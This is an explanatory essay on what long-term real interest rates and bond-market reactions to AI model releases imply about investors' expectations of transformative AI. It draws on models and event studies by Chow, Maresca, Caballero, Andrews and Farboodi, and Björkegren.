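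Suppose a bond makes a single payment of $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. If nobody expects transformative AI and the bond yields 2.5%, it costs $47.67. Now suppose transformative AI arrives after ten years and raises short-term real rates to 10% from then on. An investor who knew this would want 2.5% a year for the first ten years and 10% a year for the next twenty, an average of about 7.5%, so she would pay only $11.61.

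Investors who give that future a 20% chance will pay 0.8 × $47.67 + 0.2 × $11.61 = $40.46, which is a yield of 3.1%. With a 50% chance, the yield is 4.1%. Averaging the two yields instead of the two prices would give 3.5% and 5%, which are too high. A bond's price can't fall below zero, so a 20% chance of transformative AI can lower the price by at most 20%, however extreme the AI future is. A 20% fall in price adds only about three quarters of a percentage point to a 30-year bond's yield.

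The table shows the yield on this bond under three scenarios for what happens after ten years. In the first, growth rises to about 5% and short-term real rates go to 5.5%.

| Chance that investors give the AI future | Short rates go to 5.5% | Short rates go to 10% | Everyone dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
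| 90% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 10.7% |

Growth of 30% would look almost the same as extinction, because short rates of 31% for 20 years make the bond nearly worthless.

A modest chance of transformative AI has little effect on long-term yields. Even a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, which most people would find terrifying, adds less than half a percentage point to the 30-year yield. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within a decade could accept a 30-year yield of 3%, but someone who is 90% sure of it would think that yield is too low.

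The essay based its comparison on the probabilities of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain does. Her 2020 analysis gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to 2040, well within the life of a 30-year bond. Chow and colleagues calculated that her probabilities implied substantially higher interest rates than those of the time. The argument therefore seriously challenges people who think there is at least an even chance of transformative AI in the next 15 years or so, but only weakly challenges people who put the chance at one in five.

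### Why have real rates risen since 2021?

Real rates were low when the essay came out. The American 30-year real rate had averaged 0.7% over 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in the autumn of 2021. Rates have risen a lot since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin puts the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. According to the asset manager State Street, the ten-year TIPS yield rose from about −1.1% in mid-2021 to about 1.9% in April 2026.

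| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | below −1% | below 0% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026 | about 1.9% | 2.75% |

The timing of the rise in the ten-year yield doesn't fit an AI explanation well, because nearly all of it happened before the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. The 30-year yield, however, rose by more than a point afterwards. A 30-year yield is roughly an average of the yield for the first ten years and the yield for the next twenty. The yield for those later years rose from about 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3.2% in spring 2026. (These figures are rough, because the bonds also pay interest along the way.) That yield would rise if investors had come to expect AI to transform the economy in the late 2030s or the 2040s, but it would also rise if they had become more worried about government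 debt in the 2040s.

Halperin thinks the rise in real rates is probably due to monetary policy. When a central bank fights inflation, it raises interest rates faster than prices and wages can adjust, so real rates go up and growth slows for a while. High real rates of this kind reflect tight policy and are not evidence about growth in 2045. The effect should normally fade within a few years, but Nagel's *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (2026) gives a reason it might not. In his model, people form their long-run inflation expectations from experience and don't foresee that inflation and real rates will later reverse, so long-term real rates move about as much as short-term ones.

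Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested several explanations for the rise in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put this rate about one percentage point higher than in 2020. They used four models that estimate it daily from bond prices, and added up the changes during three-day windows around relevant news to see how much of the rise had happened then.

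News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, which the researchers think is near the upper end because they chose the fiscal events generously. Major AI model releases accounted for none of it, since the estimates fell around them. Monetary policy didn't account for any of it either. The researchers' figures imply that the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 1.2 percentage points in total around the Federal Reserve's meetings between January 2020 and September 2025, and rose by about 2.7 percentage points on all other days.

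That last result counts against Halperin's explanation but doesn't refute it. Investors may have come to expect tighter policy between meetings, when bad inflation figures came out. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that AI optimism could likewise have spread gradually through earnings calls and rumours rather than on model release days. They call the rise in rates a puzzle.

They suggest looking for global causes, because rates have risen in many countries. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) also finds the rise well beyond the United States. Geopolitical tension is one candidate. Savers in Asia and the oil-exporting countries have long held large amounts of Western assets, and if they cut back, Western governments and companies have to offer higher rates to borrow. War and the threat of it can also lead governments to borrow more to spend on their armed forces. Investment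 in low-carbon energy may add to demand for capital, and after the inflation of the early 2020s investors may want more compensation for holding government debt.

AI may already be raising interest rates in a way that doesn't depend on anyone expecting it to be transformative. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this is probably pushing up rates. He cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest investment-grade bond ever issued. A company will borrow that much if it expects good profits from AI or fears falling behind, even if it thinks economic growth will stay at 2%. The borrowing would raise rates while it lasted even if the data centres turned out to be a bad investment.

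Central bankers disagree about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that he had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce, which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply a lower natural rate.

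### What odds do the yields of 2026 imply?

To turn the 2.75% yield of March 2026 into odds, one has to know what the yield would have been without AI. Suppose again that transformative AI would arrive after ten years and lift short-term real rates to 10%. The implied chance depends heavily on the starting point:

| 30-year real yield if nobody expected transformative AI | Implied chance of transformative AI after ten years |
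| --- | --- |
| 2.75% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 9% |
| 2.0% | 25% |
| 1.6%, the level at the end of 2022 | 36% |

In the bottom row, AI accounts for the entire rise since the end of 2022, which is hard to believe when the natural rate estimates fell around model releases and so many other things could explain the rise. The top row is hard to rule out, because economists don't know the AI-free yield to within half a percentage point, and a difference of that size changes the answer by roughly 14 to 18 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch note that estimates of the natural rate vary widely from model to model, and that each is itself highly uncertain.

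Halperin's public claims are mostly consistent with this. He told Roytburg that if growth of 5% or 10% or more were coming, its effect on real rates would "swamp everything else", and that executives who predict it are describing a world with real rates near 10%. That is right if investors are certain of 10% growth, but it is too strong for 5% growth. By his own rule, 5% growth would raise real rates by only about three points even if investors were certain of it, and would add about 0.3 points to a 30-year yield if they gave it a one-in-five chance of starting in ten years. In the March interview he was more cautious and said that 5% growth would be hard to read from interest rates. He claimed only that rates rule out the most extreme growth over a short horizon, and he thinks a rapid acceleration is quite possible in the longer run, perhaps in 20 years.

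Anyone who bet at the end of 2022 that long-term real rates would rise, as the essay suggested, was ahead by March 2026. The 30-year yield had risen by more than a percentage point, which would cut the price of a bond like the one in the example by roughly a quarter. But the essay recommended the bet to people who expected AI sooner than investors did, and no one has shown that rates rose for that reason.

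## Could rates stay low even if investors expected transformative AI?

The calculations that turn bond yields into odds of transformative AI all rely on the growth formula, so they assume that investors who expect an AI boom will demand higher interest rates to lend. Several economists have given reasons why they might not. Workers who fear AI might save more, for instance, or most of the gains from AI might go to people who save much of what they earn. If such effects are large enough, a 30-year real yield of 2.75% is weak evidence that investors think transformative AI is far off.

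### Saving against the loss of a job

People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, but those who think AI may take their jobs have more reason for what economists call precautionary saving. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by PIMCO, an asset manager that runs large bond funds, suggests that households at greater risk of displacement may save more and buy assets they consider safe. That would lower the natural rate of interest in the medium term, even if AI raised growth in the long run. PIMCO adds that AI could also lower yields by improving the outlook for government finances.

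Under Chow and colleagues' baseline assumptions, a worker who expects his spending to grow by 1% needs about 2% interest to lend. If he also saw a 2% chance that AI would halve his spending within the year, he would lend at 0%, because a dollar would be worth twice as much to him if that happened. If he saw a 5% chance, he would accept losing almost 3% a year to keep his money somewhere safe.

The benchmark finding that uninsured income risks don't change the effect of growth on rates applies to risks that stay the same when people start to expect faster growth. If the same AI news makes people expect a boom and fear for their jobs, the expected growth pushes rates up while the fear pushes them down.

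Precautionary saving alone can't keep rates low when investors expect an explosive boom, as long as workers share in it. If the worker expected his spending to grow by 30%, the 2% chance of losing half of it would cut the interest rate he needs only from 31% to 27%. To bring the rate back to 2%, he would have to expect an 18% chance of that loss every year. But with 5% growth, the 2% chance cuts the rate he needs from 6% to less than 4%, enough to make a moderate boom hard to see in bond yields.

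### Who sets the price of a safe bond?

The growth formula treats the economy as one typical person who receives all the growth. An automated economy could grow very fast while most of the gain went to people who own shares and data centres.

Suppose the worker who expects 1% growth can trade bonds with an owner whose spending will grow by 30%. The worker will lend at 0%, but the owner won't lend for less than 31%. At any rate in between, the worker wants to buy bonds and the owner wants to sell them, borrowing against her future wealth to spend more now. If she can borrow as much as she likes, she will push the rate up a long way. But lenders rarely accept uncertain future wealth as collateral. Once she reaches her borrowing limit, the worker's demand for safety sets the rate, which settles near 0%. The economy's average growth then has no direct effect on the rate.

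In 2026, Maresca, a doctoral student at New York University, built a model with unequal households. Under his baseline assumptions, growth rises from 2% to 11%. By Halperin's rule of thumb, the safe interest rate should rise by about nine percentage points, but in the model it falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%. This combination makes sense if households that could lose wages will pay a lot for safety, and if the people who own most of the shares want a large reward for taking on more risk because they are already heavily exposed to how AI turns out.

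Maresca describes the effect on bond yields as negative but muted at every maturity, even if AI spreads quickly. The earlier example of a 30-year bond, in which AI arrives after ten years or not at all, shows how that can happen.

| Chance that investors give the AI future | Yield if AI lifts short-term rates to 10% | Yield if AI lowers short-term rates to 0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
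| 20% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

Economists are so uncertain about what the yield would be without AI that they couldn't detect a 20% chance of AI in the last column. If they don't know which column applies, they also can't tell whether a rise in yields means that investors have become more confident about AI or less confident.

The result depends on what stops workers and owners from trading with each other. A worker who fears that AI will take his job, and who expects shares to return 20 percentage points more than bonds, has two reasons to buy shares in AI companies. If many workers did so, they would shrink the equity premium and need fewer bonds. A large premium could persist because many households own few or no shares. But pension funds already hold shares on behalf of workers who would never buy any themselves.

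Owners can also borrow through their companies. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the major AI companies' capital expenditure began to exceed their operating cash flow in late 2025, and that they raised more than $100 billion of new debt. Their bonds would suit a worker who fears that AI will succeed, because the companies are least likely to default if it does. But $100 billion is less than 1% of the $17 trillion of Treasury bonds in private hands, so the companies would have to borrow many times more to meet widespread demand for safety.

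### A race to own capital

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had found that rates would rise sharply. In its model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. Each household then receives a share of the AI labour based on how much capital it owns that day. In the baseline, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, so every household has a reason to accumulate capital beforehand.

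Holding bonds doesn't win an investor any AI labour in this race. Suppose $100 of capital earns $3 a year in rent, and there is a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives next year. If it does, the extra capital would get its owner AI labour worth $150, and a 5% chance of that is worth $7.50. The capital is then worth $10.50 a year to its owner, and nobody will hold a $100 bond that pays much less. If bonds paid only 3%, everyone would try to borrow at that rate to buy capital.

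Maresca calculated interest rates under two sets of odds for the arrival of transformative AI, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one based on Metaculus forecasts. The table shows rates in the model's first year, before AI arrives.

| Odds that households believe | Bond | No race for AI labour | AI labour shared in proportion to capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.1% | 9.9% |
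| Cotra | 30 years | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Without the race, only expected growth affects rates, as in Chow and colleagues' model without extinction risk. One-year rates hardly move because transformative AI probably won't arrive next year, but 30-year rates are two to three times the 2.75% yield of March 2026. With the race, 30-year rates are more than four times that yield. If this model were right, low yields would be even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

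The same households save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. Because they are identical, they all accumulate more capital without any of them getting ahead, and they all consume less than if they had agreed not to compete. Identical households also never lend to each other, so the interest rate in the model is only the rate at which none of them would want to lend or borrow.

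The two models give different results because only one includes inequality between households. In the 2025 model, every household owns the same amount of capital and will own the same amount of AI labour. All of them expect to become rich, so a bond is of little use to them, and holding one means falling behind other households. In the other model, some households will lose their wages and gain little in return. A bond protects them when AI arrives, so they accept a low return on it.

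The 2025 result also depends on leaving bonds out of the race for AI labour. If bonds counted towards a household's share, they would carry the same bonus as capital, so their interest rate would have to match the rent on capital. That rent falls as households save more, so the race would then push short-term rates down. It isn't obvious that bonds should be left out, because Maresca allows that the rich might win control of AI through politics as well as markets. A politically connected investor with $10 million of Treasuries may have at least as good a chance of gaining that control as one with $10 million of office buildings.

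### When the gains go to people who save

AI could also lower rates by enriching people who save a lot. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes research by Ludwig Straub and colleagues, who found that among Americans born in the same decade, the highest-earning tenth have a saving rate 10 to 20 percentage points above everyone else's. If AI moves income from wages to profits, total saving should therefore rise.

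Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model around this. Data centres do work that people used to do, and the income goes to the owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake. The richer they are, the lower the return at which they are willing to hold their wealth. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth. If ρ is 3% and the rate starts at 2%, doubling the owners' wealth lowers it to 1.5% and quadrupling it lowers it to 1%. These numbers are only an illustration, since Caballero doesn't fit the model to data.

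In that formula the economy has finished growing. While it is still growing, the rate in his model is

i = ρ − θc + g

where c is the owners' consumption and g is its growth rate. Growth raises the rate point for point, just as it does in Chow and colleagues' baseline. In Caballero's account, investors become more optimistic about AI than the evidence warrants and pour money into it, holding back their own consumption to do so, and the interest rate rises. It falls below its old level only later, and only if the boom lasts long enough to build the necessary capital. If investors lose their optimism too early, the economy slides back to where it began.

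So the 30-year yield could look ordinary even if investors expected an enormous AI boom. Suppose short-term real rates are 4% for ten years of building and 1.5% for the next twenty. The 30-year yield is then about 2.3%, slightly less than the 2.5% it would be without AI. But the yield for the first ten years should then be well above the yield for the next twenty, and in spring 2026 it was lower, at about 1.9% compared with 3.2%. Caballero's model could still explain today's yields if investors expected the building to continue into the 2040s, but then it wouldn't explain why rates should be low.

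Silicon Continent's *R without G* describes the long-run real rate as the price that balances the wealth people want to hold against the supply of assets, which includes government debt, physical capital and the stock market value of profits. AI would increase both. If it moved 10% of American income, which totals roughly $30 trillion a year, to people who save 15 percentage points more of their income, saving would rise by about $450 billion a year. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI data centres and equipment will total $7.6 trillion over five years, or about $1.5 trillion a year. The comparison is crude, partly because some of that spending is outside the United States, but it suggests that investment will outweigh the extra saving for now. The columnist reports a growing consensus that AI will push the natural rate up.

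Whether rates would fall afterwards depends on whether capital keeps earning a high return. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulating capital normally lowers interest rates, because hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. He thinks advanced AI and robotics are likely to break this link, presumably because machines could supply the hands as well as the hammers. Caballero assumes that returns eventually fall because data, power and firms' capacity to absorb AI limit how much of it the economy can use. If Trammell is right, owners of capital could keep investing at high returns and would have little reason to lend to a government at 1%.

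The owners in Caballero's model hold capital rather than government bonds, so their saving lowers Treasury yields only if they also want to keep part of their wealth in safe assets. That is plausible. *The Safe-Debt Laffer Curve* (Caballero, 2026) models wealthy investors who reinvest in safe assets part of what they earn from absorbing government debt. But that paper is about the cost of government borrowing, so it doesn't show how much of an AI fortune would end up in Treasuries.

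### Better goods instead of more of them

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who objects that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improved greatly while their prices stayed the same, he argues, a dollar would be worth more in the future than it is now. People would then want to save more, and interest rates could fall as AGI arrived.

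Suppose everything becomes 30% better in a year, prices don't change, and the official price index misses the improvement. A dollar next year will buy 30% more enjoyment. But a lender will also get 30% more enjoyment from what she already buys, so she will value anything extra less. Under the baseline assumption that γ is 1, these two effects cancel, and she needs the same interest as before. If γ is 3, she needs much more interest. She will accept less only if γ is below 1, which is near the bottom of the usual range. So unmeasured quality improvements could keep a boom from showing up in interest rates, but they would lower rates only if people don't much mind uneven consumption. If the index did count the improvement, statisticians would record 30% real growth and the usual formula would apply.

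Decker's argument is stronger for entirely new products. If a treatment in 2045 could add ten healthy years to someone's life, even a rich person would value another $50,000 to pay for it. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of extra spending but not reversed it. The commenter expects most investors who foresee AI raising their own consumption to think that extra money will matter less to them, and concludes that low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

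Past growth also included many new goods, from antibiotics to mobile phones, and Chow and colleagues still found higher real rates where forecasters expected faster growth. So Decker's objection works only if a much larger share of growth comes from new goods with AI than with earlier technologies. If new goods cancelled half of the effect of growth on rates, 30% growth would still mean a real rate of about 16%. With 5% growth, the rate would be 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from the rate in an ordinary economy.

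### Extinction, and the strength of the evidence

None of these mechanisms removes the effect of extinction risk on rates, because displaced workers and rich investors benefit from their savings only if they survive. Maresca's 2025 model leaves out catastrophe.

Low rates can't show that investors ignore the risk of extinction if they also fear that AI will make them poorer, because the two fears push rates in opposite directions. The worker in the earlier example, who expects 1% growth and sees a 2% chance that AI will halve his spending this year, needs 0% interest. If he also sees a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone, he needs 2%, the same as if he had never heard of AI. Some investors may also save as if extinction were impossible because they plan only for futures in which they survive. This is a mistake under the growth formula, but there is too little evidence about how people respond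 to such risks to rule it out.

Even a modest chance that rates don't respond to AI greatly weakens the evidence from low rates. An observer who trusts the growth formula might think there was only a 2% chance of seeing a 30-year yield as low as 2.75% if investors were nearly certain of transformative AI within a decade, and a 60% chance if they weren't. For her, the yield is 30-to-1 evidence that they weren't nearly certain. If she then gives a 10% chance to the possibility that expecting AI has no effect on yields, the 2% becomes about 8%, and the evidence shrinks to 8 to 1. At a 30% chance, it shrinks to about 3 to 1. Believing in the race for capital would barely restore the evidence's strength, because the race can only lower the original 2%.

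If investors expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the chance that rates would stay low seems closer to 10% than 30%. Precautionary saving and new goods would each offset only part of such a large boom's effect on rates. Caballero's effect would come only after the build-out, and owners in an unequal economy would want to borrow heavily, which would push rates up. If investors expected growth of around 11%, a chance of 30% or more is reasonable given the household inequality Maresca describes, unless workers can easily buy shares or owners can easily borrow. Low yields are therefore much better evidence against an imminent growth explosion that most investors would share in than against a slower boom that enriches a minority.

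## What happens to bond yields when a new AI model is released?

Changes in yields around AI news are easier to interpret than the level of yields. An ageing population, for example, affects the level, but there is no reason to expect it to move yields in the weeks when a company releases a new model. An event study therefore compares price moves around the dates of news with moves at other times, and averages over many dates so that unrelated influences tend to cancel out.

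In a study last revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fall around major AI releases. Under the growth formula, yields should rise if a better model makes investors expect faster growth or fear extinction more.

### Thirty release dates

The study covers flagship models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four companies that most often appeared near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between chatbots' answers. Its sample has 31 releases, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They fall on 30 dates because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day.

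Andrews and Farboodi mainly used a window from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after it. They started before the release because some outsiders see models early. METR, for instance, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. They also report results for a window of 15 trading days each way.

On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Bond prices therefore rose, although MIT Sloan, summarizing an earlier version of the paper, wrote that they fell. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

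The change in yields around a single release shows very little. If a long-term yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day, it will typically move by about 47 over 61 trading days, even without any AI news. Averaging 30 separate periods of that length would cut this noise to about 9 basis points, which is still close to the size of the effect.

The windows also overlap, since thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days and the whole period has only about 800 trading days. The overlap is worst in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two trading days after Claude Opus 4.1 and 21 after xAI's Grok 4.

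Andrews and Farboodi handled overlapping windows with a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day from 30 days before a release to 30 days after. For example, it treats the change in yield on 7 August as the sum of the effects of a release day, of being two days after a release and of being 21 days after one, plus noise. The regression finds the 61 effects that best fit the whole period, and their sum is the total change across a window. This assumes that every release has the same effects and that overlapping effects add up. If releases differ, the estimates become a mixture that is hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this but prefer an imperfect correction to none.

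### Could chance explain the fall?

For the permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. They ran the regression on 5,000 of these fake sets and counted how often the change was at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value, which estimates the probability of such a change if releases had no effect on yields. The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year, which would be wrong if labs hurried out models in response to their rivals.

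The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including their bunching, and shifts the yield data. A 50-day shift pairs each release with the yields from 50 trading days later. The test uses every shift up to 199 days in each direction. If yields often fell as much under the wrong alignments as under the right one, the releases probably had little to do with the fall. The test assumes that daily yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

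Both tests cover 12 yields, seven on ordinary Treasuries and five on TIPS. With that many yields, one will often look unusual by chance. The corrected p-values allow for this by comparing the most extreme of the 12 changes in the real data with the most extreme of the 12 in the placebo data.

With 15-day windows, the corrected p-value is 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. With 30-day windows, the p-values are 0.132 and 0.150. Only one of the four is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it doesn't come from the study's main window. Trying two windows also raises the chance of getting a low p-value by luck. Doubling each test's smaller p-value, as the researchers recommend for a single overall figure, gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test. The shorter window is a reasonable choice because yields start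 to fall only 10 to 15 trading days before a release, but that pattern was found in the same data.

### Good and bad news about AI progress

Some new models disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using a Metaculus question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, the system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the corrected p-values for the two groups.

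| Releases | Test | 15 days each way | 30 days each way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 dates, forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 dates, forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 dates, forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 dates, forecast moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall in yields is much clearer around the 17 dates than in the whole sample. The result for the other 13 dates is unclear, but that doesn't prove the two groups differ, since 13 dates may be too few to reveal a modest effect. A better test is to rank all 30 dates by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and check whether the rankings agree. With 15-day windows, the rank correlation for the ten-year TIPS yield is 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the corrected p-value is 0.003. With 30-day windows, the correlation drops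 to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441.

If bad news had the opposite effect to good news, yields should have risen around the 13 dates, but they didn't. The researchers suggest these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 dates and 0.5 around the 13. However, that probability was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so these averages depend almost entirely on releases in 2022 and 2023.

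### What would investors have to believe?

In the growth formula, a lower real rate means slower expected growth, a lower risk that money becomes worthless, or more uncertainty about growth. Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula to work out how much beliefs would have to change to explain the fall in real rates. They calculated the real rates that TIPS imply for loans starting ten years from now, when AI might be affecting growth. An average release lowered these rates by about a tenth of a percentage point compared with other dates.

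Uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to explain the fall in yields. Small differences in growth compound, so uncertainty should lower the most distant rates most, but the fall was about the same across the horizons studied. That leaves two explanations. One is that the average release lowered expected annual growth, by 0.049 percentage points if γ, the dislike of uneven consumption, is 2. The other is that it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, because a bond is worthless in both.

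A change in the odds of extreme outcomes can't be the only cause. Such a change would raise the prices of Treasuries and TIPS of the same maturity by the same proportion, just as the risk of extinction left the ratio between the $130 share and the safe bond unchanged. But Treasuries gained more than TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer, though the difference is only marginally significant at nine years and clearer at longer maturities. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation in the long run.

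Added up over 30 releases, the implied changes are a fall of 1.47 points in annual growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk, and both are hard to believe. Chow and colleagues' baseline has consumption per person growing by only 1% a year, so a 1.47-point cut would more than wipe out that growth. For yearly risk to fall by 2.93 points, investors in November 2022 would have had to put it at 2.93% or more, which is about a 45% chance over 20 years, and then lower their estimate. The researchers grant that the numbers may seem surprisingly large and call the model's assumptions implausible.

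Yields also keep moving the same way, which is odd because good and bad surprises should roughly balance. If the fall is real, AI news has kept surprising investors in one direction, much as it surprised the forecasters whose record Todd examined. In that case, long-term bonds were too cheap before the releases, and buying them three weeks before each one would have made money on average, which is the opposite of the bet Chow and colleagues recommended.

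### Does this mean that markets doubt transformative AI?

The study first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). By September it had its present title, and some readers thought the answer to the title's question was no. That version used 15 release dates from five labs. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the fall in yields in its abstract as lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. In an October op-ed, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote that, judging by bond markets, investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth.

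The 2026 version has twice as many dates and moves DeepSeek, the only one of the five labs with open-weight flagship models, to a separate check. Yields still fall, but the researchers now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. This is consistent with the earlier view. If investors thought AI could never matter much to the wider economy, a new model shouldn't move Treasury yields, so a reaction is evidence that they think it might. But the growth formula must also be right for the fall in yields to show that investors expect slower growth.

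Maresca and Caballero have since proposed models in which yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth, because displaced workers or rich owners save more. Both rely partly on AI news making shareholders richer. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the releases. This counts somewhat against these explanations but doesn't rule them out, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period and their gains wouldn't show up directly in those prices.

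### Open-weight and closed models

The flagship models in the main sample are all closed, meaning the companies don't release the trained parameters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) adds open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models released from late 2022 to August 2025. With 15-day windows, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the change was roughly zero.

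Open and closed models advance the same technology, and Metaculus forecasts of general AI moved similarly around releases of both. If bond investors cared only about how soon powerful AI will arrive, yields should have moved in the same direction too. Investors may also care about who gains. A closed model can concentrate profits in a few companies, while any firm can run and adapt an open one. Björkegren puts the price of open models at 70 to 90% below that of equally capable closed models. If the gains reach more people, more bond buyers should expect to consume more, which should raise yields. Open models might also lead many firms to borrow to build their own computing systems, which would push rates up directly.

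The contrast may be a coincidence. Björkegren warns that the dates of the two groups could have coincided with unrelated market moves, and he found the rise around open releases harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. He found no meaningful difference when he compared releases by the model's performance or by its distance from the best model of the time, or when he compared open models from Chinese labs with other open models. Dividing 47 releases in several ways gives a fair chance that one division will seem to matter, although Björkegren's main question was about licensing from the start.

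He found no meaningful difference by the direction of the Metaculus forecast either, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's most striking result. Their sample differs from his because it includes releases up to December 2025 and leaves out most open models. When they added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases as a check, yields still fell around the dates when forecasts moved earlier, but the result was less statistically significant. Until someone explains the disagreement, neither way of dividing the releases deserves much confidence.

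### Does faster growth make government debt safer?

The calculations so far assume that Treasuries are certain to pay what they promise. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron drop that assumption in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post on the blog thetwocents. They argue that AI news may lower yields by making US government debt safer. Falling yields would then reflect more optimism about growth.

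They argue that faster growth shrinks the federal deficit because it raises revenue much more than spending. When incomes rise, people move into higher tax brackets, so revenue grows faster than the economy. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health programmes, depends mostly on how many people are eligible. Social Security pensions depend on past wages when someone first claims them, but afterwards rise only with prices. A smaller deficit gives investors less reason to fear that the government will let inflation erode its debt.

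The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, estimates what would happen if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade. Revenue would fall by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health programmes, would fall by only $43 billion. The total deficit would grow by $388 billion, less than the difference between the two, presumably because the CBO also expects slower growth to lower interest rates. Slightly faster growth should have roughly the opposite effects.

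Over decades, these sums have a large effect on the debt. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a report for the German development bank KfW, cites the CBO's projection that US government debt will rise from 101% of GDP now to 172% in 2056. In Bales's own simulation, debt reaches 185% of GDP without any help from AI, 161% if AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and 139% if it adds 0.4.

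The likely effect on yields is much less certain. It depends on the revenue elasticity, which is the percentage by which revenue grows when GDP grows by 1%. Bales uses 1.53, from Kung and colleagues' paper, but their blog post gives both 1.07 and 1.53. A rough check supports the higher figure. If revenue starts at about $5 trillion a year, grows by 4% annually and moves in proportion to GDP, a 0.1-point slowdown in annual GDP growth would reduce revenue by about $360 billion over the decade. The CBO's estimate is $572 billion, about 1.6 times as much.

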